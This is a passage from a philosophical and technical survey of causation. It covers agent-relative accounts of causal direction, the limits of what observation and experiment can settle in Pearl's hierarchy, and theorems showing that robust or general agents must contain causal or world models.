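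A system that acts might still lack a full causal understanding. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent. The most limited kind has learned only what follows from its own actions. A second kind understands that the same relationships hold when other agents act. A third understands that they hold in nature when nobody acts. A machine of the first kind could plan competently as long as its own actions were the only causes that mattered. It would fail when it had to learn from watching somebody else, or when the cause was not an action at all, such as a leak that emptied the barometer.

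## Formal models in which causal structure depends on available actions

In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) try to give Price's view of causation a physical basis by describing the parts of a machine that learns only what follows from its own actions. This "causal agent" has sensors, which the world changes, and actuators, which it uses to change the world. A memory records both, and a learning part searches for a function from the actuator record to the sensor record. The agent needs a steady supply of low-entropy energy, because sensors and actuators in thermal equilibrium with their surroundings would produce only noise.

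Milburn and Shrapnel think that sensors alone would not be enough to learn causal structure. The temperature and light sensors on a Mars rover show the same daily pattern, but changes in one reading do not cause changes in the other. Papineau would reply that records of more variables might reveal the causal structure. The causal agent doesn't need those extra records, because it can act and see what happens.

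### Learning an XOR gate

In the main example, the agent faces a device that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The agent sets each of two actuators to 0 or 1, and each actuator applies a force to particles resting in two hollows. If the settings match, the forces cancel and the particles stay put. If the settings differ, a particle can drop into a central hollow, where the sensor detects it and records a 1. The agent has only its records and knows nothing about the particles or hollows.

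There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, and a single formula covers them all:

f(x, y) = a ⊕ bx ⊕ cy ⊕ dxy

Here ⊕ means XOR, and a, b, c and d are switches inside the agent, each set to 0 or 1. The agent starts with random switch settings and takes random actions. After each action, it compares the formula's output with the sensor's reading and changes the switches if the two differ. The search ends when the mismatches stop, at b = c = 1 and a = d = 0, which makes the formula XOR.

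Milburn and Shrapnel use a standard result from learning theory to estimate how many trials an agent needs. Suppose a function has fitted every trial so far. For the agent to be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that the function will fail on at most a fraction ε of future trials, the number of trials N must satisfy:

N ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

If the agent picks its actions uniformly at random, any wrong function fails on at least a quarter of trials, because it gives the wrong output for at least one of the four input pairs. With ε = 1/4 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 30 trials for a device that works perfectly. Errors in real devices slow the learning. If the device is too hot, the sensor reads 1 almost regardless of what the agent does, so the agent has nothing to learn.

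The agent's past is whatever its memory has accumulated, ordered by an internal clock, so it doesn't need to know which way time runs in the universe at large. It can tell sensors from actuators because the world does work on sensors, while actuators do work on the world. Running everything backwards would turn sensors into actuators and vice versa.

Milburn and Shrapnel illustrate this with a simpler agent that fires particles at a hill. Low-energy particles roll back to it, and high-energy particles go over the top and never return. In the time-reversed version, the agent's low-energy particles still come back, but a high-energy particle occasionally arrives from the far side. What the agent has learned is unchanged, and Milburn and Shrapnel speculate that no agent could discover the global direction of time from its own learning.

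Even if they are right, the example reverses the agent's surroundings along with the agent. The model doesn't include the two oppositely oriented agents that Price's argument needs, because Milburn and Shrapnel hold that an agent's arrow of time must align with that of its local environment.

They also admit a deficiency that Price pointed out. The XOR agent chooses its actions at random, so it hardly controls them, and only the adjustment of its switches resembles deliberation. The model has no counterpart to Ramsey's agent, for whom the present choice is the ultimate contingency.

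The randomness also ensures that nothing about the device influences the agent's actions. The agent is in effect running a randomised trial, so any reliable correlation between its actions and the sensor readings must come from the actions' effects. This would not be guaranteed if the agent acted for reasons that were correlated with the state of the device.

It is also unclear how much of the model is relative to the agent. In 2020, Milburn and Shrapnel called causal relations perspectival because each agent's memory holds a different random history. But two agents with entirely different histories would both learn XOR. In the journal version, *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (2023), Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans say that all machines with the same hardware in the same environment learn the same causal relations, and they attribute the perspective to the hardware instead.

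This second claim is easier to defend. Suppose an agent controls only one of the XOR device's inputs. It will learn that the device copies its action if the other input is stuck at 0, and that the device reverses its action if the other input is stuck at 1. Both conclusions are correct, because XOR implies both results.

Milburn and colleagues go further and say that causal relations "just are" the learning machine's internal settings. The XOR example doesn't support this, because the device would respond the same way if no agent had ever learned about it, and an agent whose switches settled on a different function would be wrong about the device.

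### Defining causes by elementary actions

It is clear what the XOR agent's actions are and what they act on, but in economics this is often unclear. To find out how gross national product affects employment, for example, one has to know which policies count as interventions on gross national product. But the usual definition of an intervention is itself causal, so applying it requires already knowing some of the causal structure. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) try to avoid this circularity.

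The circle can make causal models impossible to test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a reading on which an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the probabilities that the model predicts for that intervention. No experiment could then refute the model, because an action that produced different probabilities would not count as the intervention. The paper also proves that no reading can avoid the circle while meeting four natural requirements.

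Janzing and Garrido Mejia's solution is to start with the actions. They take as given a set of elementary actions, which are roughly the things that someone can do to the system in one step. X then causes Y if every elementary action is of one of two types:

- it changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y;
- it leaves X alone but changes the relation between X and Y.

For example, a child puts a ball on a sloping track at height X, and detectors at the bottom measure its speed Y. Replacing the child with an older one, who tends to put the ball higher, changes the heights but not how speed depends on height. Moving the detectors further along the track changes how the measured speed depends on height, but not where the child puts the ball. So height causes speed. Speed would count as the cause only if an elementary action could change the speeds without changing how height is distributed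 at each speed. That would require replacing the child and moving the detectors in carefully matched ways, which is not a single elementary action.

The definition gives stranger results for an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn starts with 5 blue balls and 5 red ones, and a player can do any of four things:

| Action | Blue | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a red ball with a blue one | 6 | 4 | 10 |
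| Replace a blue ball with a red one | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Add a red ball | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Remove a red ball | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Replacing a ball changes the number of blue balls but preserves the rule that red equals 10 minus blue. Adding or removing a red ball breaks the rule without changing the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls.

Suppose the player can add or remove blue balls instead of red ones. By the same reasoning, the number of red balls is now the cause. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out this reversal in a version with many colours. The replacements are the same in both games, but they count as interventions on blue in the first and on red in the second. Janzing and Garrido Mejia concede that this dependence on the other available actions may be worrying, but they see no way around it when inspecting the system doesn't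 reveal which variable an action intervenes on.

Players of the two games would agree about the result of every action but disagree about the claim "if there had been one more blue ball, there would have been one fewer red". In the first game, the claim is true, because the only way to get another blue ball in a single step is to replace a red one. In the second, it is false, because the action that counts as an intervention on blue is adding a blue ball, which leaves 5 red ones. So counterfactuals about variables can depend on which actions are available even when counterfactuals about the actions themselves do not.

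Within each game, data can determine the direction of causation. The LiNGAM algorithm looks for an ordering of the variables with independent background influences. If the player of the first game tosses a separate coin to decide on each action, LiNGAM will infer from the numbers of balls that blue causes red. Papineau's account similarly bases causal direction on independent influences, which in the urn are the player's own actions.

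Causal direction can also change while the available actions stay the same. In another example, a keeper can change the number of rabbits in a hutch, the amount of food or the rabbits' appetite. If food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises the total amount eaten but not the amount per rabbit, so by the definition consumption per rabbit causes total consumption. If food is short, adding rabbits reduces the amount per rabbit but doesn't change the total, so total consumption causes consumption per rabbit. The direction depends on how much food there is, so the keeper can't reverse it by thinking about the hutch differently.

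Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest that some familiar causal questions, such as whether income affects life expectancy, are unclear because nobody has specified the actions. A cash grant and a second job might raise someone's income by the same amount, but the second job could also leave them with less sleep. Similarly, a strict speed limit and better public transport might both reduce traffic on a road, but the speed limit would send drivers onto other roads.

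Janzing and Garrido Mejia reject the option of asking only about specific treatments, such as the grant, and giving up questions about income, because they think that understanding a complex system requires knowing how its internal variables are related. They also show that causal relations defined by elementary actions fit consistently into a larger causal graph that includes the variables controlling those actions. The question about income can therefore have an answer, but only after someone has specified which actions are elementary.

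### Whether relative means subjective

*A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (2024), the journal version of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's paper, says that causal relations are defined by "the interface between the system and an external agent" and are not an internal property of the links between variables. Another of the paper's toy models shows why this doesn't imply that causation is subjective.

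One can picture the toy model as two towns. Prices drive wages in the first, and wages drive prices in the second. Two officials study only the average price and average wage across both towns. The official who can act only in the first town finds that average prices influence average wages, and that changing average wages does not affect average prices. The official who can act only in the second town finds the reverse. Each is right about the effects of the actions available to them, and anyone who knew how both towns worked could predict both findings.

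"Subjective" can also mean that a causal model describes an agent's attitudes. *Subjective Causality* (2024) proves that if an agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it had a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function. An observer could therefore work out the agent's causal model from its choices. The model might still be false. For example, someone who consistently paid to have mercury drawn out of barometers to bring rain could have preferences that fit a causal model, but that model would be wrong about what causes rain.

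An agent's actions can make a relation well defined without letting the agent learn everything about it. *Causal Direction in Causal Bayes Nets* (2026) points out that an outside influence on X may have no effect on the probability of Y, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose an agent can move a heater's dial only between two low settings that heat the room by the same small amount. Moving the dial will not change the room's temperature, whether the dial controls the temperature or a thermostat sets the dial according to the temperature. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs an action that moves the dial further or one that changes the temperature directly.

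In *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) makes a more radical proposal, arguing for a general reduction of claims about interventions to claims about probability. Bareinboim and colleagues take their theorem about the limits of observational data to show that causal claims are irreducible, a conclusion Mohseni challenges.

Mohseni also offers a theorem in the style of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that anyone who thinks the order of an endless series of coin tosses doesn't matter must have the same expectations as someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. He concluded that people can make sense of unknown chances using only degrees of belief. A causal counterpart would let them make sense of unknown causal structure in the same way.

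This kind of reduction need not conflict with what Bareinboim and colleagues proved. In the earlier dice example, one can add a variable that records whether somebody has misreported the sum as 2. The probability of a zero difference given that intervention is then an ordinary conditional probability, 1/6. But somebody who has seen only honest reports has no data about misreports, so they must get the probability from an experiment or from prior assumptions.

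The reduction also doesn't specify which actions the added variable represents. Misreporting the sum and turning the dice by hand would need different variables. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes a related point about Pearl's definition of a causal network, under which a network is causal only with respect to a particular collection of interventional distributions. We can't establish that the network is causal without first specifying that collection.

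The urn and the two towns prove that causal direction can coherently depend on the available actions, but not that it usually does. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that for many technical devices, such as a box of electrical circuits, an engineer can open the box and find out which voltage a knob controls. They also leave open why some actions are more elementary than others, a question they place outside their framework. A machine's designers answer part of it when they choose its actuators, but a motor command is very different from an intervention on someone's income.

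Neither construction covers the choices on which the main decision theories disagree, because the XOR agent acts at random and the urn's player tosses coins. If a predictor had foreseen the player's moves and filled the urn accordingly, the moves would no longer be independent of the urn's starting contents. The player would then have to decide whether to hold those contents fixed when comparing moves, and could not determine this from a list of elementary actions.

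## What observation and experiment can and cannot settle

Even when people agree on which variables a causal model contains and which actions count as interventions on them, data can't always settle the rest, however much there is. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general limit, the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three causal levels (observation, intervention and what would have happened in a particular case).

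The theorem compares structural causal models that share the same observable variables. Write M ~ᵢ M′ if two models give the same answer to every level i question, and let M* be the true model. A higher level j "collapses" to level i if every model that matches M* at level i also matches it at level j:

M* ~ᵢ M implies M* ~ⱼ M, for every model M

If level j collapsed to level i, anyone with complete data at level i could build any model that fitted the data and use it to get correct answers at level j. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The theorem already assumes complete data at level i, so a larger sample would not help.

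### From observation to intervention

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, like fair coins, but they always agree. With U as a fair coin, one explanation is that X causes Y:

X ← U
Y ← X

Another is that Y causes X:

Y ← U
X ← Y

Both models produce two 0s half the time and two 1s half the time, so no number of observations favours either. Under do(X = 1), the first model gives Y = 1 with probability 1, while the second gives it with probability 1/2, because Y still follows the coin.

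In a third model that fits the same observations, the coin sets both variables directly and neither affects the other. The general proof uses this idea. Whenever variables in a model depend on one another, a single hidden background term could set them all and reproduce the observations exactly. When no variables depend on one another, one can add a causal influence that does not change the observations. Level 2 therefore never collapses to level 1, even in exceptional models.

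In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures how much observation can leave open. Suppose ten variables always agree because one follows a coin and each of the others copies some other variable. A billion different arrangements of the copying would look the same to an observer. In a larger example, 21 variables always agree and each of 100 causal links between them may or may not exist, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible models. If all are equally likely, a learner that only observes has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working out the effects of interventions, however much data it collects. An experimenter needs only ten different interventions, provided they repeat each one often enough to learn the exact probabilities.

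Researchers infer causes from observations by adding assumptions. Emadi shows that observations determine every level 2 answer if the causal graph is known, the background influences are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs. If some variables share hidden causes, even a known graph may not be enough. Papineau's inference from correlations to causes is consistent with the theorem because it also adds an assumption about the causal model. It assumes that background influences are independent, which correlations alone do not reveal.

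### What an agent learns by acting

An agent that can intervene could in principle close the gap between levels 1 and 2 by trying every action. But agents usually choose actions for their payoffs, which affects what data they get. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent that assigns probabilities to causal models, takes the action with the highest expected value (including the value of what it expects to learn) and then updates its beliefs.

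In one example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises afterwards, so they never see anything that contradicts their belief. Skipping the ritual once would show that their counterfactual is false, but they don't test it because they believe that skipping the ritual would be disastrous and teach them nothing.

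In another example, a colonial governor is just as certain of a false model, but luckier, because acting on it reveals his mistake. He offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the cobra population to fall. Instead, people breed cobras to collect the bounty, some escape, and the population rises. The governor then revises his model and withdraws the bounty.

Experimenting forever doesn't guarantee stable beliefs either. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two options pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which. In fact, both pay off 50% of the time. Whichever option it keeps choosing will look like the worse one, so it will eventually switch, and then switch back. Each result is possible under both of its hypotheses, so it never rules either out.

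All three cases depend on what the agent considered possible at the start. Halpern and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete and places some value on being surprised. This agent is more willing to try unfamiliar actions, mainly when the familiar ones give poor results.

But an agent doesn't need every level 2 answer to choose well. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows how causal knowledge can reduce the number of interventions worth trying. For example, if a drug affects survival only through blood pressure, an agent that sets the blood pressure directly has no reason to vary the drug too. Given a causal diagram, the agent can discard redundant interventions, and any that could never be best, before it knows any average payoffs. Observations usually leave several diagrams possible, so Park and Lee also give a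 method for finding interventions that would be best under at least one of them.

### From intervention to the single case

It is harder to get from level 2 to level 3 by acting. Suppose an experimenter assigns a treatment X at random. Y = 1 means the patient survives, and U is again a fair coin. In the first model, Y ← U, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, Y ← X xor U, so Y is 1 when X and U differ.

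| Coin U | First model, X = 0 | First model, X = 1 | Second model, X = 0 | Second model, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

Every column contains one 0 and one 1, so both models imply that half the patients survive if treated and half survive if untreated. Setting Y directly doesn't help, because it has no effect on X in either model. Emadi proves that no number of experiments setting these variables to fixed values can distinguish the two models.

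A patient who received the treatment and survived has X = 1 and Y = 1. In the first model, U must be 1, and the patient would also have survived without treatment. In the second, U must be 0, and the patient would have died without it. Across the whole population, the treatment affects nobody in the first model, while in the second it saves half the patients and kills the other half.

If instead a fraction w of patients follow the second model and the rest follow the first, the treatment kills a fraction w/2 of all patients, and every experiment still gives the same results. The general proof similarly swaps outcomes in a small fraction of cases, which changes some level 3 answers but keeps every level 2 probability the same.

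Level 3 sometimes collapses to level 2. If Y always copies X, for example, experiments determine all the counterfactuals, because they leave no variation for a background term to explain. Such models have measure zero, but they needn't be rare in practice, because real systems aren't drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Engineers often try to build devices whose outputs copy their inputs.

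### Testing the assumptions that would close the gap

If data don't settle level 3, we have to rely on assumptions, so it matters whether anyone can check them. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a precise standard for this. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of tests whose chance of accepting it when it is false stays below a fixed limit, and whose chance of accepting it when it is true approaches 1 as data accumulate. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is biased is verifiable, but the hypothesis that it is exactly fair is not, because any finite run of tosses that fits a fair coin also fits a coin with a tiny bias.

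These hypotheses differ topologically. A set is open if, for every point in it, all sufficiently close points are also in it. The set of biased coins is open, since a small enough change to a biased coin leaves it biased, but the set containing only the fair coin is not. Earlier researchers showed that the verifiable hypotheses about observations are exactly the open sets of probability distributions. Ibeling and Icard extend this result to experiments, generously assuming that the learner can sample every conceivable experiment at each step.

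Ibeling and Icard then prove that the cases in which level 2 facts determine all level 3 facts form a meager set. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every region contains a smaller region that the set misses entirely. The fractions on the number line are an example of a meager set. A meager set contains no open set apart from the empty one, so no experiment could verify that the world belongs to it. They conclude that no assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual inferences can be verified, even by ideal experiments. Knowing the order in which the variables occur doesn't change this.

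How much this matters depends on the case. Finite tests can't verify that a device always copies its input, because a device that fails once in a billion trials would pass them too. But if experiments show that the device copies its input with probability at least 1 − ε under each setting of the input, then in at least 1 − 2ε of cases the output would match the input under both settings, so the counterfactual answers are almost fixed. In the coin example, by contrast, perfect experimental data are compatible both with the treatment killing nobody and with it killing half the patients.

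### Assumptions that determine level 3 answers

In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) show that assumptions can fix every level 3 answer without singling out one model. It is enough that any two models satisfying the assumptions differ only in how they label the values of each background term, a relation called exogenous isomorphism. For a fair coin U, the models Y ← U and Y ← 1 − U are related in this way, because swapping heads and tails turns one into the other. No relabelling turns Y ← U into Y ← X xor U, because it would have to swap heads and tails when X is 1 but not when X is 0.

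Chen and Du identify a class of models, which they call triangular monotonic, in which the variables have a causal order and raising a variable's own background term either always raises that variable or always lowers it. The XOR model is outside this class because raising U raises Y when X is 0 and lowers it when X is 1. Within the class, observational data are enough to determine all level 3 answers if the causal order is known and the background terms are independent.

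In medicine, this kind of assumption means that a treated patient whose blood pressure is higher than that of 90% of treated patients would, without treatment, have had higher blood pressure than 90% of untreated patients. This is a strong claim about how individuals respond, and a trial that measures each patient under only one treatment can't confirm it. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, call this assumption rank preservation. They also discuss monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment either never raises anyone's outcome or never lowers anyone's.

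Data can still refute some of these assumptions. In the drug example from the first section, a randomised trial would find that 40% of people survive without the drug and 25% survive with it. Someone might assume that the drug never saves anyone and conclude that it kills exactly 15% of the population. The trial is consistent with this, but 44% of patients survive when doctors choose whom to treat. If the drug never saved anyone, survival could not exceed the 40% seen without it, however doctors chose their patients.

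The same figures set limits on the harm. To account for the doctors' results, the drug must be one that would save at least 4% of the population. The share it would kill is 15 percentage points larger than the share it would save, so it must be at least 19%. Anyone whom the drug would kill either took it and died or went without it and lived. These two groups make up 30% of the population, so the share whom the drug would kill is between 19% and 30%. Statisticians call finding such a range partial identification, and the range may be narrow enough for some purposes. According to the full model, the share is 22.5%.

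### Which goals need which level

Wu and Wang give a rule for working out which level a question belongs to. They treat each person as having one outcome under each possible action. If the answer depends only on how outcomes are distributed under each action considered separately, level 2 is enough. If it depends on how the same person's outcomes under different actions are related, the question belongs to level 3.

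Most choices among future acts need only level 2. To calculate causal expected utility, an agent works out the average result of each act separately and compares the averages. In the drug example, treating only patients with hypertension gives 47% survival, which is better than treating everyone or nobody. A trial that recorded hypertension would show this, so the agent could choose the best policy without knowing what would have happened to any particular patient under a different policy.

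Goals about harm are different because the agent's best choice can depend on which model is right, even when its goal and experimental data are the same. Suppose an agent must decide whether to give the treatment from the coin example. If it only wants as many survivors as possible, it has no reason to prefer either option under either model. If it also wants to avoid killing anyone who would otherwise have lived, it can treat everyone under the first model, but under the second the treatment would kill half of them.

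Blame also depends on which model is correct. If a treated patient died, they would have died anyway under the first model, but the treatment killed them under the second. Wu and Wang, like Pearl, connect such questions to the legal "but for" test.

A goal can refer to what would have happened anyway without requiring level 3. For example, an agent could try to raise the survival rate above what it would have been if nobody had taken the drug. That requires only two averages, because each death the drug causes cancels out a life it saves. A goal requires level 3 when it treats gains and losses differently or concerns a particular person. The wording of an objective can therefore determine whether experiments could ever settle what it requires.

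Some questions, such as how much a drug helped the people who took it, fall on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. On Pearl's convention, this question can count as level 3, because it combines the treatment people received with one they did not. Wu and Wang put it at level 2, because it compares two averages within the same group. They point out that the disagreement is about classification. In a randomised trial, the effect on those who took the drug is the same as the average effect on everyone.

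### Missing data and missing facts

These results might seem to support causal perspectivalism. Two agents could agree about every observation and experiment and still disagree about what would have happened, and perhaps each is right from its own point of view.

The causal hierarchy theorem can't establish perspectivalism, because it assumes there is a true model M* and concerns which other models fit the same data. If two agents disagree about a level 3 question, at most one of them agrees with M*. Perspectivalism requires both to be right, but the theorem shows only that neither may be able to prove the other wrong. The theorem can't refute perspectivalism either, because it assumes the kind of fact that perspectivalists question.

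The uncertainty in the coin example looks like ordinary ignorance. "Every experiment" there means every way of setting X and Y. Someone who could also see the coin could learn which model was right by watching just one treated patient, because when X is 1, the two models give opposite results for each side of the coin. So what experiments can settle depends partly on the equipment. Park and Lee describe systems in which an agent can send different versions of the same input to different mechanisms. A shop might show a customer one price while sending another to the software that recommends products. This allows some level 3 claims to be tested directly, but only where the system permits it.

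Level 3 claims are more open to doubt when there is no coin to look at. Bareinboim and colleagues mention that the statistician Philip Dawid has been sceptical about whether such claims are meaningful. Suppose Y depends on a radioactive decay that begins only after somebody sets X, and that the decay is irreducibly random. There may be no fact about how this decay would have turned out if X had been different. A model with a background term U supplies an answer by holding U fixed, but U may be only a label for what happened. In that case, an agent's level 3 answer would reflect a choice about what to hold fixed. The level 2 facts would be unaffected, since anyone could still measure how often Y is 1 under each setting of X.

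Another argument for perspectivalism might start from the origin of causal hypotheses. The agents that Halpern and colleagues describe already have causal models to which they can assign probabilities. Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that updating probabilities does not explain how a learner first acquires causal ideas, and discusses a theory on which cues about agency help the learner acquire the concept of an intervention. Even if that theory is right about how a learner gets the concept, the truth of causal claims could still be independent of the learner, as with Ismael's pragmatic dependence.

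Unidentifiable counterfactuals cause a practical problem for someone building an agent, even if there are facts about all of them. Two machines could have unlimited data from every experiment on X and Y and still disagree about whether the treatment killed a patient. The difference would have to come from their initial assumptions, which their designers may have chosen deliberately or introduced by accident through the architecture or training method. If the machines' only goal were to maximise the number of survivors, they would still act the same way, but if their goal were to avoid killing patients, one might give the treatment and the other withhold it.

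## What capable agents must have learned

Another way to study an agent's counterfactuals is to work out what it must know from what it can do. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The proof supports a much weaker claim, that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. Even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would fit that description.

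Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

### Adapting to a changed environment

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes one decision and receives utility that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. The agent may observe only a few of these variables. A causal model here is a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes, which is enough to answer level 2 questions.

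The changes to the environment are "local interventions". Each one alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3 to it. Mixtures of these, in which different interventions happen with known probabilities, also count. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

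Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that matter for utility, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. This assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect they could drop it. The second is that the best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are, because otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing about them.

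Under these assumptions, an agent's optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal model of every variable that influences utility, except in a set of cases with measure zero. One exception is when a variable affects only the spread of outcomes, not their average, so the best decision never depends on it. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies for any goal involving the same variables.

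The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor deciding whether to give painkillers to patients who may have either of two diseases, X and Y, that nobody can observe directly. Suppose a painkiller is worth 2 points to a patient with Y and −1 to a patient without it. Let p be the unknown proportion of patients who would have Y if somebody cured them all of X. The painkiller would then be worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. If somebody cured them all of Y instead, it would be worth −1.

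Now tell the doctor that a random fraction q of the patients received the cure for X and the rest received the cure for Y. The average value of the painkiller is:

q(3p − 1) + (1 − q)(−1) = 3pq − 1

An optimal doctor gives the painkiller when this is positive, so she switches at q = 1/(3p). If she switches at q = 2/3, then p must be 1/2. Now suppose we repeat the procedure but give everyone X instead of curing it, and she switches at q = 1/2. Then the proportion with Y is 2/3. Having X raises the chance of Y from 1/2 to 2/3, so X causes Y. We learned this from her prescriptions alone. The general proof applies the same method to one variable at a time, working backwards from utility.

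Richens and Everitt also tried the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. Even when they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between the two options, they recovered the right causal structure about 90% of the time.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's best responses to interventions already contain level 2 information. Together, the two results limit what training can achieve. Suppose a program learns to predict a disease from its symptoms using only records in which the two occur together. If the records don't show which causes the other, no amount of them will make the program robust to interventions on both, unless its design includes a correct assumption about the direction of causation.

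"Must have learned" is slightly too strong. The theorem shows that a robust agent's policy contains the causal information, but not whether the agent learned it from data or an engineer built it in.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Few agents could adapt to every local intervention. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an agent that can achieve many goals in a fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities.

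Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, on every goal of depth n or less, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

The recovery algorithm gives the agent goals that amount to bets about the environment. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and we want to recover this number from the agent's choices. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

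- press a red button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most k times;
- press a blue button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open more than k times.

When k is small, blue is the better bet, and when k is large, red is. An optimal agent switches to red at k = 30, the median number of openings, so we estimate the probability at about 30%. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model without looking inside the agent. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then:

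|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with 100 pulls has depth 201. For a transition with probability 1/2, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value if the agent is optimal, and within 0.1 even if the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as an optimal agent would. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it usually fails. For rare events, the bound allows an error that is large relative to the probability.

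Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As they increased the agents' training data from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error for goals built from up to 50 repetitions fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked.

These agents planned with explicit models, however, so the experiment tests the recovery method, not whether agents develop models that weren't built in. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses agents without explicit models, which may store only Q-values, their estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. The paper gives conditions under which these estimates are enough to recover the environment's dynamics.

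### Agents that need to know less

Richens and colleagues also prove that some competent agents need no world model. They define a myopic agent as one that pursues only goals its first action must achieve immediately. To be optimal, it needs only a list of which action is best for each set of target states. Any such list would also be optimal in an environment where all actions had the same effects, whatever the probability of a given transition, from 0 to 1. The agent's choices therefore don't limit what any individual transition probability could be.

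Even a myopic agent has counterfactuals. If one lever is more likely than another to open the door, the agent must choose the better lever, although it need not know whether that lever works 2% or 90% of the time. Its choices depend on comparing what would happen under each action, and the simplest kind of planning requires only that comparison.

An agent that pursues a single long-term reward falls somewhere in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. There are mⁿ ways to assign an action to each state, and learning which one is optimal rules out many possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits, far too few to specify hundreds of transition probabilities precisely.

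A complete set of transition probabilities can leave causal questions open. Suppose pressing a switch usually turns on both a lamp and a fan, and they are always on or off together. The lamp's circuit may power the fan, or the fan's circuit may power the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent that only presses the switch can achieve all its goals without knowing which is true. But an agent needs to know which circuit powers the other if it has to cope with somebody cutting the lamp's circuit.

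Richens and colleagues make this point about any two variables in the same state. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also suggest there may be an "agential" version of Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which different capabilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

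The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that chose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so at δ = 1/2 its choices might reveal nothing.

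Cifuentes's theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can't choose the right button without knowing how often the door opens, even though it may never see the door open. After choosing, it can act at random, since the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that the theorem might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long, and that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it observes.

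*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) does use goals about observations, and requires low regret only on average. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will produce a certain result. If one outcome has a 90% chance, an agent whose success rate is 5% below the best possible bets the wrong way only about 5.6% of the time. The closer the odds are to even, the less a wrong bet lowers the success rate, so low regret reveals most about predictions whose odds are far from even.

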